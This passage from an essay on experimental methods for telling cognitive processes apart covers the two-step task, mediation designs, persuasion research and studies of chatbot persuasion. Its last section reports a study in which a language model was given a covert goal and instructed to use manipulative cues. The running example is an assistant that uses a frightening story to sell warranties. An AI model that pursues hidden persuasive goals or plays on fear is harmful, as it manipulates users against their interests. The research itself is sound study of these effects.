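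All of this work either assumes a planner or treats it as an obstacle to finding the reward. A shop that wants to separate inference from affect instead needs to know the process. An experimenter can study the process more directly by paying people, so that everyone presumably wants the same thing, and examining how they try to get it.

### The two-step task

Psychologists have used one such experiment for over a decade to separate habit from planning. Habit means repeating whatever led to a reward before, and researchers call it *model-free* because it uses no model of how the task works. Planning is *model-based* because it uses such a model to predict what each option will lead to. This is a well-studied attempt to identify a cognitive process from choices alone, though the distinction is not the one between affect and inference.

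Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, and B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses between two further options, each of which pays money with some probability. The payment probabilities drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

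The revealing trials are those in which a rare transition comes before a reward. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in b and wins money there. Out of habit, they would choose A again because it ended in a reward. A planner would see that b has become more attractive and that B usually leads to b. If the win raises the estimated value of b by 0.2, the value of B rises by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the value of A by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The two processes therefore predict different tendencies to stay with the same symbol:

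| Previous trial | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Stay |

In statistical terms, habit produces an effect of reward alone, and planning produces an interaction between reward and transition. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found both. The estimated effect of reward was positive in 14 people, the estimated interaction was positive in 10, and both were positive in seven.

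They also fitted a hybrid model that takes a weighted average of the values from habit and from planning. The median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning. When they compared the hybrid with four simpler models, including pure habit and pure planning, they estimated a 92% chance that the hybrid was the most common in the population. Many later studies used the planning weight as a measure of how a person makes decisions.

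### Habits that look like planning

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) tested this reading by simulating agents whose processes were known. It used the original task and a simpler version in which 80% of transitions were common and each state had a single option. In the simpler version, the reward probability was 80% in one state and 20% in the other, and the two probabilities swapped from time to time. An agent that worked purely by habit showed a strong interaction between reward and transition in this version, the supposed signature of planning.

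The agent had not used the transitions. When it strongly favored one symbol, that symbol was usually the correct one, and the correct symbol tends to produce rewards after common transitions and failures after rare ones. The agent was likely to stay after those trials because it already favored the symbol. Akam and colleagues removed the false signature by adding a variable to the analysis for whether the choice had been correct.

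That correction doesn't help with two more sophisticated strategies. An agent using *reward as a cue* learns four fixed rules, such as "after a reward in state a, choose A" and "after no reward in state a, choose B". It never looks ahead, but its choices show the same stay pattern as a planner's. A *latent-state* agent estimates which state currently gives more reward and makes a fixed choice based on that estimate. It also doesn't simulate the consequences of its choices, and in the simpler task it got about as much reward as a planner.

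Looking at earlier trials helps to identify the agent that uses reward as a cue, because only the previous trial affects its choices, whereas a planner is also affected by older trials, with an effect that gradually fades. The latent-state agent shows the same gradual fading as a planner. Akam and colleagues could still tell these two apart by fitting full models of both to the choices, and in their simulations the model that had generated the data always fitted best. But this only works if the researcher has thought to include the latent-state strategy.

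They judged that simple habits produce too weak a false signature in the original task to have affected earlier human studies. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also showed that small changes to the design can make a purely habitual agent look like a planner. The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, optimized planning earned a reward on 55.7% of trials, optimized habit on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no benefit from planning in that task.

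One remedy is to change the task so that the rival strategies fail. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A fixed rule such as "after a reward in a, choose A" stops working after a swap, while a planner can adapt.

### Planners who look habitual

The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare describe encountering it in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* While they were studying habits, their participants' choices showed negative effects of reward that neither habit nor planning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story. In one version, magic carpets fly to one of two destinations, and the story explains why they sometimes end up at the wrong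 one.

In a poster also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) compared the results with earlier data. The rewards and transition probabilities were the same as in the original task.

| Version of the task | People | Median weight on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues' original study | 17 | 0.39 |
| Earlier replication by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 |
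| Magic carpet story | 21 | 0.76 |
| Spaceship story | 24 | 0.79 |

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated pure planners who misunderstood the task. Some treated one of the first symbols as unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. Others learned more from common transitions than from rare ones. The standard analysis classified both kinds as mixtures of habit and planning, although neither had any habits. Misunderstanding the task can therefore make planners look partly habitual, but better instructions might also encourage people to plan.

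The spaceship version provided a further test, because different pictures at the start of a trial could have the same meaning. Rewards affected later choices about as much when the picture changed but kept its meaning as when the picture stayed the same. A simple habit should attach to a particular picture, so this result suggests that a mistaken model of the task was responsible.

Feher da Silva and Hare published the full study in 2020 and argued that people primarily plan in this task. That claim is still disputed. Other researchers later gave the magic carpet instructions to 59 new people and again found a mixture of habit and planning, even after excluding everyone who had failed a question about the rules. Misunderstanding the task can look like habit, but it may not account for all the apparent habit in real people.

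Researchers still use the planning weight. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports an average weight of 0.63 and interprets it as a mixture of the two processes. The fitting procedure recovered the weights well in simulated people whose weights were known, with a correlation of 0.82. But the simulated people followed the hybrid model, so this check shows only that the procedure works if that model is true. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) found that task demands guide which strategy people use, so one weight for a whole session may also be too simple.

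### What a comparison of models can establish

Comparing models can show that one proposed process explains people's choices much better than another without showing that either is right.

Suppose the shop lets 100 customers who bought the warranty after the alarming story cancel it the next day. The shop compares an inference model, which predicts that 95% will keep the warranty, with a fear model, which predicts 50% because fear fades overnight. Seventy customers keep it. These data favor the fear model by about 30 billion to one. But even if the fear model were true, 70 or more customers would keep the warranty only about once in 25,000 tries. Perhaps the story frightened some customers and persuaded others, or perhaps many regretted the purchase but didn't bother to cancel.

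The shop can detect this kind of failure by checking whether its best model reproduces the data. Feher da Silva and Hare ran this check on the hybrid model and found that even its best-fitting version didn't reproduce how people's choices depended on the previous four trials.

A good match would not show which process produced the choices, because an unlisted process may predict the same ones. If customers bought the warranty because they had come to like the assistant, and that liking also faded overnight, the shop could not use its test to distinguish liking from fear, however many customers it observed. It would need to change one without changing the other.

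## Experiments in psychology and economics that isolate one process

Researchers can separate two processes by changing something that should matter to only one of them and seeing whether the influence changes. Suppose the shop picks a random half of the customers who bought the warranty after the alarming story and tells them that its failure figures were wrong. If 30% of those customers cancel, compared with 10% of the others, some of the purchases probably depended on the figures. That conclusion assumes that the correction affects purchases only by changing what customers believe about breakdowns. But customers might also cancel because the correction calmed their fear or annoyed them.

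These experiments always need such an assumption, because a researcher can choose what people see and hear but not what they think or feel.

### Randomizing the mediator as well as the message

Researchers usually randomize the message but measure the mediator, such as fear, without manipulating it. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, showed that when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, this design alone can never establish whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative.

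A common remedy is to run two separate experiments. The shop shows that the story frightens people and then, with other customers, that frightening people increases sales. It seems to follow that the story increases sales through fear. But Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives an example in which each link has an average effect of +20 points and the effect through the mediator is −20 points. Ten customers are enough to produce these figures:

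| Customers | What the story does to their fear | What fear does to their buying | Sales the story gains through fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Frightens them | Stops them buying | −3 |
| 1 | Calms them | Stops them buying | +1 |
| 6 | Nothing | Makes them buy | 0 |

The story increases the number of frightened customers by two, and frightening all ten instead of none would add two sales. Yet the story reduces sales by two through fear, because the customers it frightens are not the ones who buy when frightened.

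Imai and colleagues propose designs that combine the two experiments more carefully. In a *parallel design*, the shop would randomize only the message for some customers. For the rest, it would randomize both the message and each customer's fear, if it had some way to set fear. In the invented figures where belief and fear act separately, the story raises purchases by 35 points when the shop randomizes only the message. When the shop also sets fear, the story can no longer change it and raises purchases by only 20 points. The shop could then attribute the other 15 points to fear.

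This subtraction is valid if, for every customer, fear has the same effect on buying after the story as after the plain statement. The shop can check whether that is true on average, but not whether it is true of each customer, as the proof requires. The subtraction also requires that customers behave the same way at a given level of fear whether it arose naturally or the shop produced it.

Brain stimulation is one of the few ways to manipulate a mental process directly. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment by Knoch and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to alter activity in one brain region while people decided whether to accept fair or unfair offers of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether they were receiving the pulses, so they had little reason to behave unnaturally. But the pulses affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones, which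 suggests that the subtraction would not be valid in this experiment.

In a *crossover design*, each person receives both messages, and the researcher holds the mediator during the second message at the level it reached during the first. This would let the researcher observe the mixed case, but only if the first message had no lasting effect, which is unlikely with the alarming story. The design can work when the mediator is written down, because the researcher can then copy it exactly, which isn't possible with a customer's fear. To study discrimination in hiring, for example, Imai and colleagues suggest taking real résumés from Black applicants, changing only the names to ones that sound white, and sending the two versions to different employers. This keeps the applicants' qualifications at their natural level.

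When researchers can't set an emotion directly, they can raise or lower it. In an *encouragement design*, they might ask some people to write about an event that once made them anxious. The task must affect the outcome only through anxiety, and it must not make anyone less anxious. Imai and colleagues warn that writing about a bad experience can relieve anxiety, and that people may guess the study's purpose from the task. The results apply only to people whose anxiety responds to the task.

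To compare the designs, Imai and colleagues used an experiment by Brader and colleagues on attitudes to immigration. Of 68 people who read a negative news story with a picture of a Latino man, 60% were anxious and 82% opposed immigration. Of 198 people who read other versions, 33% were anxious and 64% opposed it. Imai and colleagues then simulated a population that could have produced these results. In this population, the effect through anxiety, with the story's other effects in place, was 30 points. They calculated the range that each design would establish if the researcher did not assume that anxiety works the same way after every story:

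| Design | Range for the effect through anxiety, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomize only the story | −17.5 to 82.5 |
| Parallel design, setting anxiety directly | 9.0 to 69.3 |
| Parallel design, encouraging anxiety | 2.6 to 71.8 |

Either way of manipulating anxiety would show that anxiety increased opposition. But a path-specific objective that treats anxiety as delicate requires the rest of the story's effect, with anxiety at its baseline level. Subtracting the range for the direct manipulation from the total effect of 18 points leaves between −51 and +9 points, so the designer still wouldn't know whether the story would raise or lower opposition if it left everyone's anxiety unchanged.

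Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, favor experiments that manipulate the mediator, because analyses that don't are likely to be biased. But they also warn that a manipulation may change several mediators at once, and that it provides information only about the people whose mediator it changes. They add that effects can vary from person to person, as they do among the ten customers.

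### Strong and weak arguments

Many psychologists vary a part of the message that should affect people through only one process, rather than manipulating the mediator. Someone who thinks a proposal through should find good arguments more convincing than bad ones, while someone who doesn't may rely on a cue such as the speaker's reputation. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, called these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, and predicted that people with a personal stake in an issue would take the central one.

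They played recordings to 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each recording argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- **Personal stake:** the change might come the following year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years.
- **Source:** the recording supposedly drew on a report by a high-school class or by a national commission under a Princeton professor.
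- **Arguments:** the speaker gave eight strong arguments with statistics and other data, or eight weak ones that relied on opinions and anecdotes. One weak argument was that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

The quality of the arguments made more difference to students with a stake in the change than to those without one. The source made a significant difference only to students without a stake. If a personal stake had simply led students to give more extreme ratings, both effects should have been larger for students with a stake.

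The test assumes that a strong argument can persuade more than a weak one only if the listener thinks about its content. In an earlier experiment by Chaiken (1980), people with a high stake were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. But Petty and colleagues pointed out that someone can notice that a speaker has many arguments without considering any of them, so they gave everyone the same number of arguments.

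Their own manipulation was also partly confounded. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, compared with 4.9 for those who heard the weak ones. The supposed source of the report changed the same rating much less, from 5.7 to 6.8. Some students may therefore have agreed with the strong version because the speaker sounded like an expert. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the source had little effect on the students who responded most to the arguments.

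Argument quality also includes both strength and valence, which Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that experiments in this tradition had mixed up. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*. They define strength as support for the claim that a proposal will have certain effects, and valence as support for the claim that those effects are desirable. In the warranty case, better statistics on failures would make an argument stronger, while a worse flood would make avoiding a breakdown seem more desirable. Customers who respond to the flood may be reasoning about the size of the loss, or they may be more frightened.

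A further assumption is that a personal stake makes people think more without making them want a particular answer. Customers who have just bought a washing machine have a stake in whether it will break down, but they also have a reason to hope it won't. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes earlier tests of the assumption as "somewhat unstable". It proposes that a stake leads to unbiased thinking only when people have few existing ideas about the topic.

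Petty and Cacioppo, working with Schumann, found the same basic pattern again in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, which compared magazine advertisements featuring sports celebrities or ordinary people. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the central prediction.

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that this pattern comes from a single process, in which people draw conclusions from whatever evidence they have the motivation and ability to use. In most experiments, the arguments are long and demanding, while the information about the speaker is short and simple, so people who make little effort use only the information about the speaker. When they made that information long and complicated, it had more influence on people with a high stake. The original experiment therefore can't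 show whether its two routes are different processes or easy and hard versions of the same one.

The central and peripheral routes also don't correspond to inference and affect. Trusting a national commission more than a high-school class is a sensible inference, even if it takes little thought. In the theory, as Simply Psychology explains, a mood can act as a cue, an argument or a source of bias, depending on how much the person thinks. If the shop varied the quality of its failure statistics and sales changed, that would be some evidence of inference. If sales didn't change, customers might be frightened, or they might trust the assistant without checking its figures.

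### Another explanation for a mood

Another kind of experiment gives people a reason to think a feeling is irrelevant, to test whether they use it as information. In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) proposed that people judge how satisfied they are with their lives partly by their current mood. Interviewers telephoned fewer than 100 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather.

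In their other experiment, people described a happy or a sad event from their lives while sitting in a soundproof room. Those who described a sad event then reported less satisfaction, unless they had a reason to blame their bad mood on the room. Giving people another explanation for a good mood made no difference. Schwarz and Clore suggested that people look for the causes of unpleasant feelings more than the causes of pleasant ones.

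The shop could tell a random half of its customers that the flickering display in the chat window makes many people tense. If these customers bought fewer warranties than the others after the alarming story, the others were probably treating their fear as a sign that the risk was high. This interpretation assumes that the remark changes only what customers take their fear to mean. But the remark could also reduce the fear itself, distract customers from the story or make them think less of the shop.

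Even if the assumption holds, the test can detect only one way fear works. A customer who buys to stop feeling frightened may do so regardless of what they think caused the fear, so a negative result wouldn't rule out the affect route. A positive result would suggest that fear influenced the purchase by changing the customer's estimate of the risk, a path that only a less strict designer permits.

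Later studies have cast doubt on the original finding. Lucas and Lawless (2013) analyzed survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable relationship between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine studies of how mood affects such judgments, generally with larger samples than the original experiments, and found at most small and inconsistent effects. If rain doesn't lower people's satisfaction, there is no effect for a question about the weather to remove. The method could still work with a feeling that reliably changes judgments, but its best-known demonstration is weak evidence that it does.

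### News that should teach people nothing

Motivated and Bayesian reasoners are hard to tell apart because both can respond to real evidence in the same way. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) avoids this problem by giving people a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the honesty of its source.

One of his questions concerned crime in the United States under President Obama. Participants learned that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008 and guessed the figure for 2016. Thaler's payment scheme rewarded them for giving their *median*, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was either higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", whose messages were always true, or "Fake News", whose messages were always false. Participants didn't know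 which source they had, and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

Suppose the message says "higher". An honest source sends this message when the truth is above the guess, and a dishonest source sends it when the truth is below the guess. Since the guess is the person's median, they think both are equally likely:

P("higher" | True News) = P(truth above guess) = 1/2
P("higher" | Fake News) = P(truth below guess) = 1/2

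An honest source and a dishonest one are equally likely to send the message "higher", and equally likely to send "lower", so neither message should change a Bayesian's estimate of the source's honesty. But a person who wants the answer to be higher may trust the source more when the message is "higher".

Thaler ran the experiment online with Americans, 987 of whom passed simple checks of attention and understanding. The main analysis used the 897 who preferred one of the two main parties. On nine political topics, they thought that messages favoring their own party's view were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. The gap was significant on eight of the topics and larger among stronger partisans. Participants trusted messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, less than messages favoring their party's view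 but more than messages against it. A second experiment a year later gave the same main results.

This inference depends on people reporting their true medians. If someone privately thinks the answer has a 70% chance of being above their stated guess, "higher" is evidence of honesty, and a Bayesian who began at 50% should move to 70%. A much smaller error could account for Thaler's result. If people thought on average that the truth had a 55% chance of being on their party's side of their guess, Bayesian reasoning alone would produce a gap of about 10 points, slightly more than Thaler found.

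Thaler considered whether people who misunderstand medians might report their average expectation instead, which would be too high or too low if their beliefs were lopsided. But the results were similar for guesses that lay exactly halfway between the person's upper and lower bounds. People might also guess hastily, then think again when they see the message and move toward their party's view. Thaler found no sign that they thought longer about welcome messages. They spent an average of 14.6 seconds on the page after a welcome message and 14.8 after an unwelcome one. Both kinds of message could still have prompted the same second thoughts.

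People might also have given partisan answers to express support for their side, without believing them. But half of the participants could revise their guesses, and they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones. Thaler argues that people who were only expressing support would already have done so in their first guess. The difference in revisions almost vanished once he controlled for how much each person trusted the source, which suggests that trust carried the effect. However, this last step is an ordinary mediation analysis, because Thaler randomized the messages but not the trust.

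*Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) used a different safeguard, a control group with no reason to hope for a particular result. People took a short IQ test and then received two reports about whether they had scored in the top half. Each report was right two-thirds of the time, and there was a 50% chance that the second repeated the first. After two matching reports, someone who began with even odds of being in the top half should raise the probability of a repeat from 50% to 64%. People who saw two flattering reports put the probability that the reports were independent about 4 percentage points higher than people who saw two unflattering ones did.

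In the control group, the reports were about a ball drawn at random, and the asymmetry disappeared. Bolte and Fan set each person's odds for the ball at roughly the odds that person had given for scoring in the top half. The comparison assumes that the two groups differed only in whether they had a reason to want good news. They may also have differed in how sure they were of the starting odds, because people estimated the odds for the test themselves but were told the odds for the ball.

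The asymmetry Bolte and Fan found was too small to produce a significant difference in how people updated their beliefs about their test performance. An experiment can therefore detect a process without showing that the process carried a large part of an influence.

A shop could use Thaler's method to test whether fear distorts its customers' reasoning. It could show a frightening picture to a random half of them, ask everyone for their median estimate of the breakdown rate, and then send messages from a source that was either always right or always wrong. If the picture led customers to trust "higher" messages more, fear would be affecting how they judged evidence. But the experiment would not detect fear that led directly to a purchase, and it would measure customers' response to an artificial message rather than to the assistant's story.

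### Comparing buyers and advertisements

Economists have looked for similar contrasts in real markets. In *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, Ackerberg (2001) studied household purchases of a new brand of yogurt. An advertisement that tells people what the yogurt is like should mainly affect those who have never tried it, since the rest already know. One that gives the brand an attractive image should affect both groups. Ackerberg found that the advertisements mainly affected people who hadn't tried the yogurt, and concluded that they worked mostly by providing information.

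This conclusion assumes that an attractive image would have influenced both groups about equally. But people may care about a brand's image only until they have their own opinion of the taste. If so, advertising that worked only through image would also affect mostly new customers.

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which a South African lender mailed loan offers to more than 53,000 former clients, randomly varying the interest rate and the design of the letter. This let the researchers express the effect of a design feature as an equivalent change in the interest rate. Including a photograph of an attractive woman increased demand by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. So did showing fewer examples of possible loans, and so did not suggesting a particular use for the money. The researchers took this as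 evidence that the letters appealed to intuition more than to reason.

The argument is that a photograph contains no information about the loan, so it can't work through inference. The recipients had also borrowed from this lender before, so a photograph is less likely to have taught them anything about the company. But some of them may have taken it as a sign that the lender had become friendlier or more professional. The assumption is weaker for the other two features. A letter with fewer examples may be easier to understand, and so could help people reason. The researchers also noted that it was hard to predict which features would matter, so the results are a poor guide to what another letter would do.

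The shop could copy this approach by adding or removing the picture of the ruined kitchen while keeping the failure figures the same. It would learn how much the picture adds to sales. To attribute those extra sales to the affect route, it would have to assume that customers learn nothing new from the picture about how much damage a leak can do.

### When differences between groups are misleading

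Like Ackerberg, researchers very often infer how something works from the kind of people it affects most. Fu and Slough (2024), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, found 125 quantitative articles that compared effects between groups in the 2021 volumes of three leading political science journals. Of these, 82% used the comparison as evidence about a mechanism.

Fu and Slough show that this inference needs an *exclusion assumption*, namely that the trait dividing the groups doesn't alter the effect of any other mechanism. Suppose the shop's failure figures have more effect on customers who had thought breakdowns were rare. If these customers are also easier to frighten, the difference could come from fear rather than learning.

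Even if the exclusion assumption holds, a further problem arises when the outcome is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose an advertisement makes everyone like a yogurt slightly more, and people buy it once their liking passes a certain level. Among 100 people who have never tried the yogurt, 20 are just below that level. Among 100 who have tried it, only 4 are, because most have already decided for or against it. The advertisement adds 20 buyers in the first group and 4 in the second, although it changed everyone's liking by the same amount and in the same way.

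Fu and Slough give an example of a get-out-the-vote campaign that works by strengthening a single motive. A separate trait makes people more inclined to vote but has nothing to do with how the campaign works. The campaign has no average effect on turnout among people without that trait, but it lowers turnout by 15 percentage points among people with it. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that the campaign acted through that trait.

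They also tested the problem with simulations based on a 2020 survey of American voters. In some of these, a message changed attitudes to greenhouse gas regulation without any motivated reasoning, yet its effect on a yes-or-no measure of support still differed between Democrats and Republicans. This makes party differences weak evidence in disputes like the one over why knowledgeable Republicans resist statements about climate change. Rating scales have the same problem, because the steps between answers may not correspond to equal changes in attitude.

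One solution is to measure something closer to what the mechanism changes. The shop could ask customers the highest price they would pay for the warranty, instead of recording only whether they buy it. If the failure figures raised that price more in one group than in another, and the exclusion assumption held, the shop could conclude from Fu and Slough's results that the mechanism was at work in at least some customers. Finding no difference would not rule out the mechanism, because it might have the same effect on everyone.

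## Experiments on how chatbots change minds

Researchers can vary what thousands of people read by changing a few lines of a chatbot's instructions. They can tell the chatbot to argue from statistics, tell stories or persuade without any evidence, and compare how far people's opinions move. If they assign the instructions at random, they can measure each instruction's effect. To learn which cognitive process carried that effect, they still have to assume that the instruction changed something that affects only one process.

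### Instructions to use facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a position on a political issue, following one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Models told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

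The researchers randomized the instructions, so the instruction to use facts caused the 2.3-point difference. Their evidence that the facts themselves made the difference is weaker. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. But the researchers didn't randomize the number of claims, and a model told to present evidence may also write at greater length or sound more confident.

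Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts more directly. Their chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In randomly chosen Canadian and Polish conversations, the researchers told the chatbot not to use facts or evidence. According to Science in Poland, this cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

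The results for voting intentions were less uniform. A chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre in Canada increased the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and by 2.5 without them. For his rival Mark Carney, and for both Polish candidates, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the instructions. Asking people how they would vote can miss changes in preference that are too small to make them switch candidates.

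Many of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims using a language model with web search, which rated 81% of them as accurate overall. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

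False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than when given the usual instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Inaccuracy is also weak evidence about the process in the listener, since false claims can persuade through inference too.

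### Removing evidence or warmth

Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), they removed one part of the conversation at a time. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, then rated it again after talking to a chatbot that argued against it. The first experiment included 1,290 people.

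| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 11.9 |
| People warned that the chatbot would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing evidence clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so the other ingredients may still matter somewhat. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's theory reduced belief by 11.8 points, a full conversation by 14.6, and a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, by 1.4.

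Removing an ingredient from a chatbot's messages approximates blocking one route of influence. A chatbot without evidence gives people little to reason from, so the remaining 3.8 points are a rough estimate of the influence of everything except evidence. The chatbot told to inform kept its evidence but became much less warm. A language model rated its messages 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than the standard chatbot's. The 11.6 points for the chatbot told to inform are a rough estimate of the influence of evidence without warmth. This reasoning resembles the separable effects approach to splitting a message.

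However, removing the evidence also changed the messages in other ways. Without evidence, the chatbot filled them with analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its first messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11. If this put some people off, the loss of about 7 points overstates how much the evidence contributed. Costello and colleagues also point out that their instruction removed several features, including facts, citations and precision.

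Removing a chatbot's friendly remarks also doesn't keep people's emotions at baseline. Someone who learns that a sinister plot never happened may feel relieved, and someone whose argument fails may feel embarrassed, even if the chatbot says nothing friendly. Either feeling could make it easier or harder to give up the belief.

Costello and colleagues also compared individual conversations. Belief fell further when the chatbot's first message contained more evidence and cited more sources, but not when it contained more rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. This correlation agrees with the randomized result, but the chatbot may have found more evidence against theories that were easy to refute, which people may have been readier to abandon anyway.

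### Do facts inform people or impress them?

A customer who reads ten failure statistics may infer the risk of a breakdown from them. Another may skip the details and make an inference about the source instead, that an assistant with so many figures must know its subject. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher calls it an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive.

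If the sheer number of facts impressed people, shorter replies should have worked less well against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues' short version contained 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 26.2 in the standard version. At Hackenburg and colleagues' rate of 0.30 points per claim, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead, the short version reduced belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The two teams studied different topics and counted claims differently, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that a few relevant facts can persuade people as much as a long list.

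Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that conversations reduced belief more in people who trusted AI more. But the conversations still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds by about the same amount. This is evidence against people deferring to machines in particular, but they may defer to anyone who seems to be an expert.

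Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found stronger signs of deference. They asked people difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then had a chatbot argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In their first experiment, 123 students each finished by discussing a question they had been unsure about. The chatbot persuaded 76% of them when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, but the difference was not significant.

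People learned from a chatbot's record when they could see it. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate chatbot 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time, so people evidently could not tell from the arguments alone which chatbot deserved trust.

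People may still have weighed the arguments. A capable model can make a wrong answer sound well reasoned, so its true and false arguments may differ less in apparent strength than the strong and weak arguments in Petty and colleagues' experiment. Jones and colleagues also found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than the chatbot's answer alone, which suggests that the content of the conversations mattered. When people were already very confident in their own answer, true arguments did persuade them more than false ones, perhaps because those people knew enough to check what the chatbot told them.

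### A covert goal, with and without manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both what a chatbot wrote and what people then believed and did. Their team at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the topic in one of three randomly assigned conditions:

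- **Explicit steering:** the researchers gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Covert goal only:** the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Information cards:** people read a one-sided set of arguments on cards and did not talk to the model.

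The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

Akbulut and colleagues counted an opinion as *flipped* if it crossed the midpoint of the scale toward the side that the model or the cards favored. They counted it as *strengthened* if the person was neutral or already on that side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the extreme. Their counts give these percentages:

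| Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal only | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

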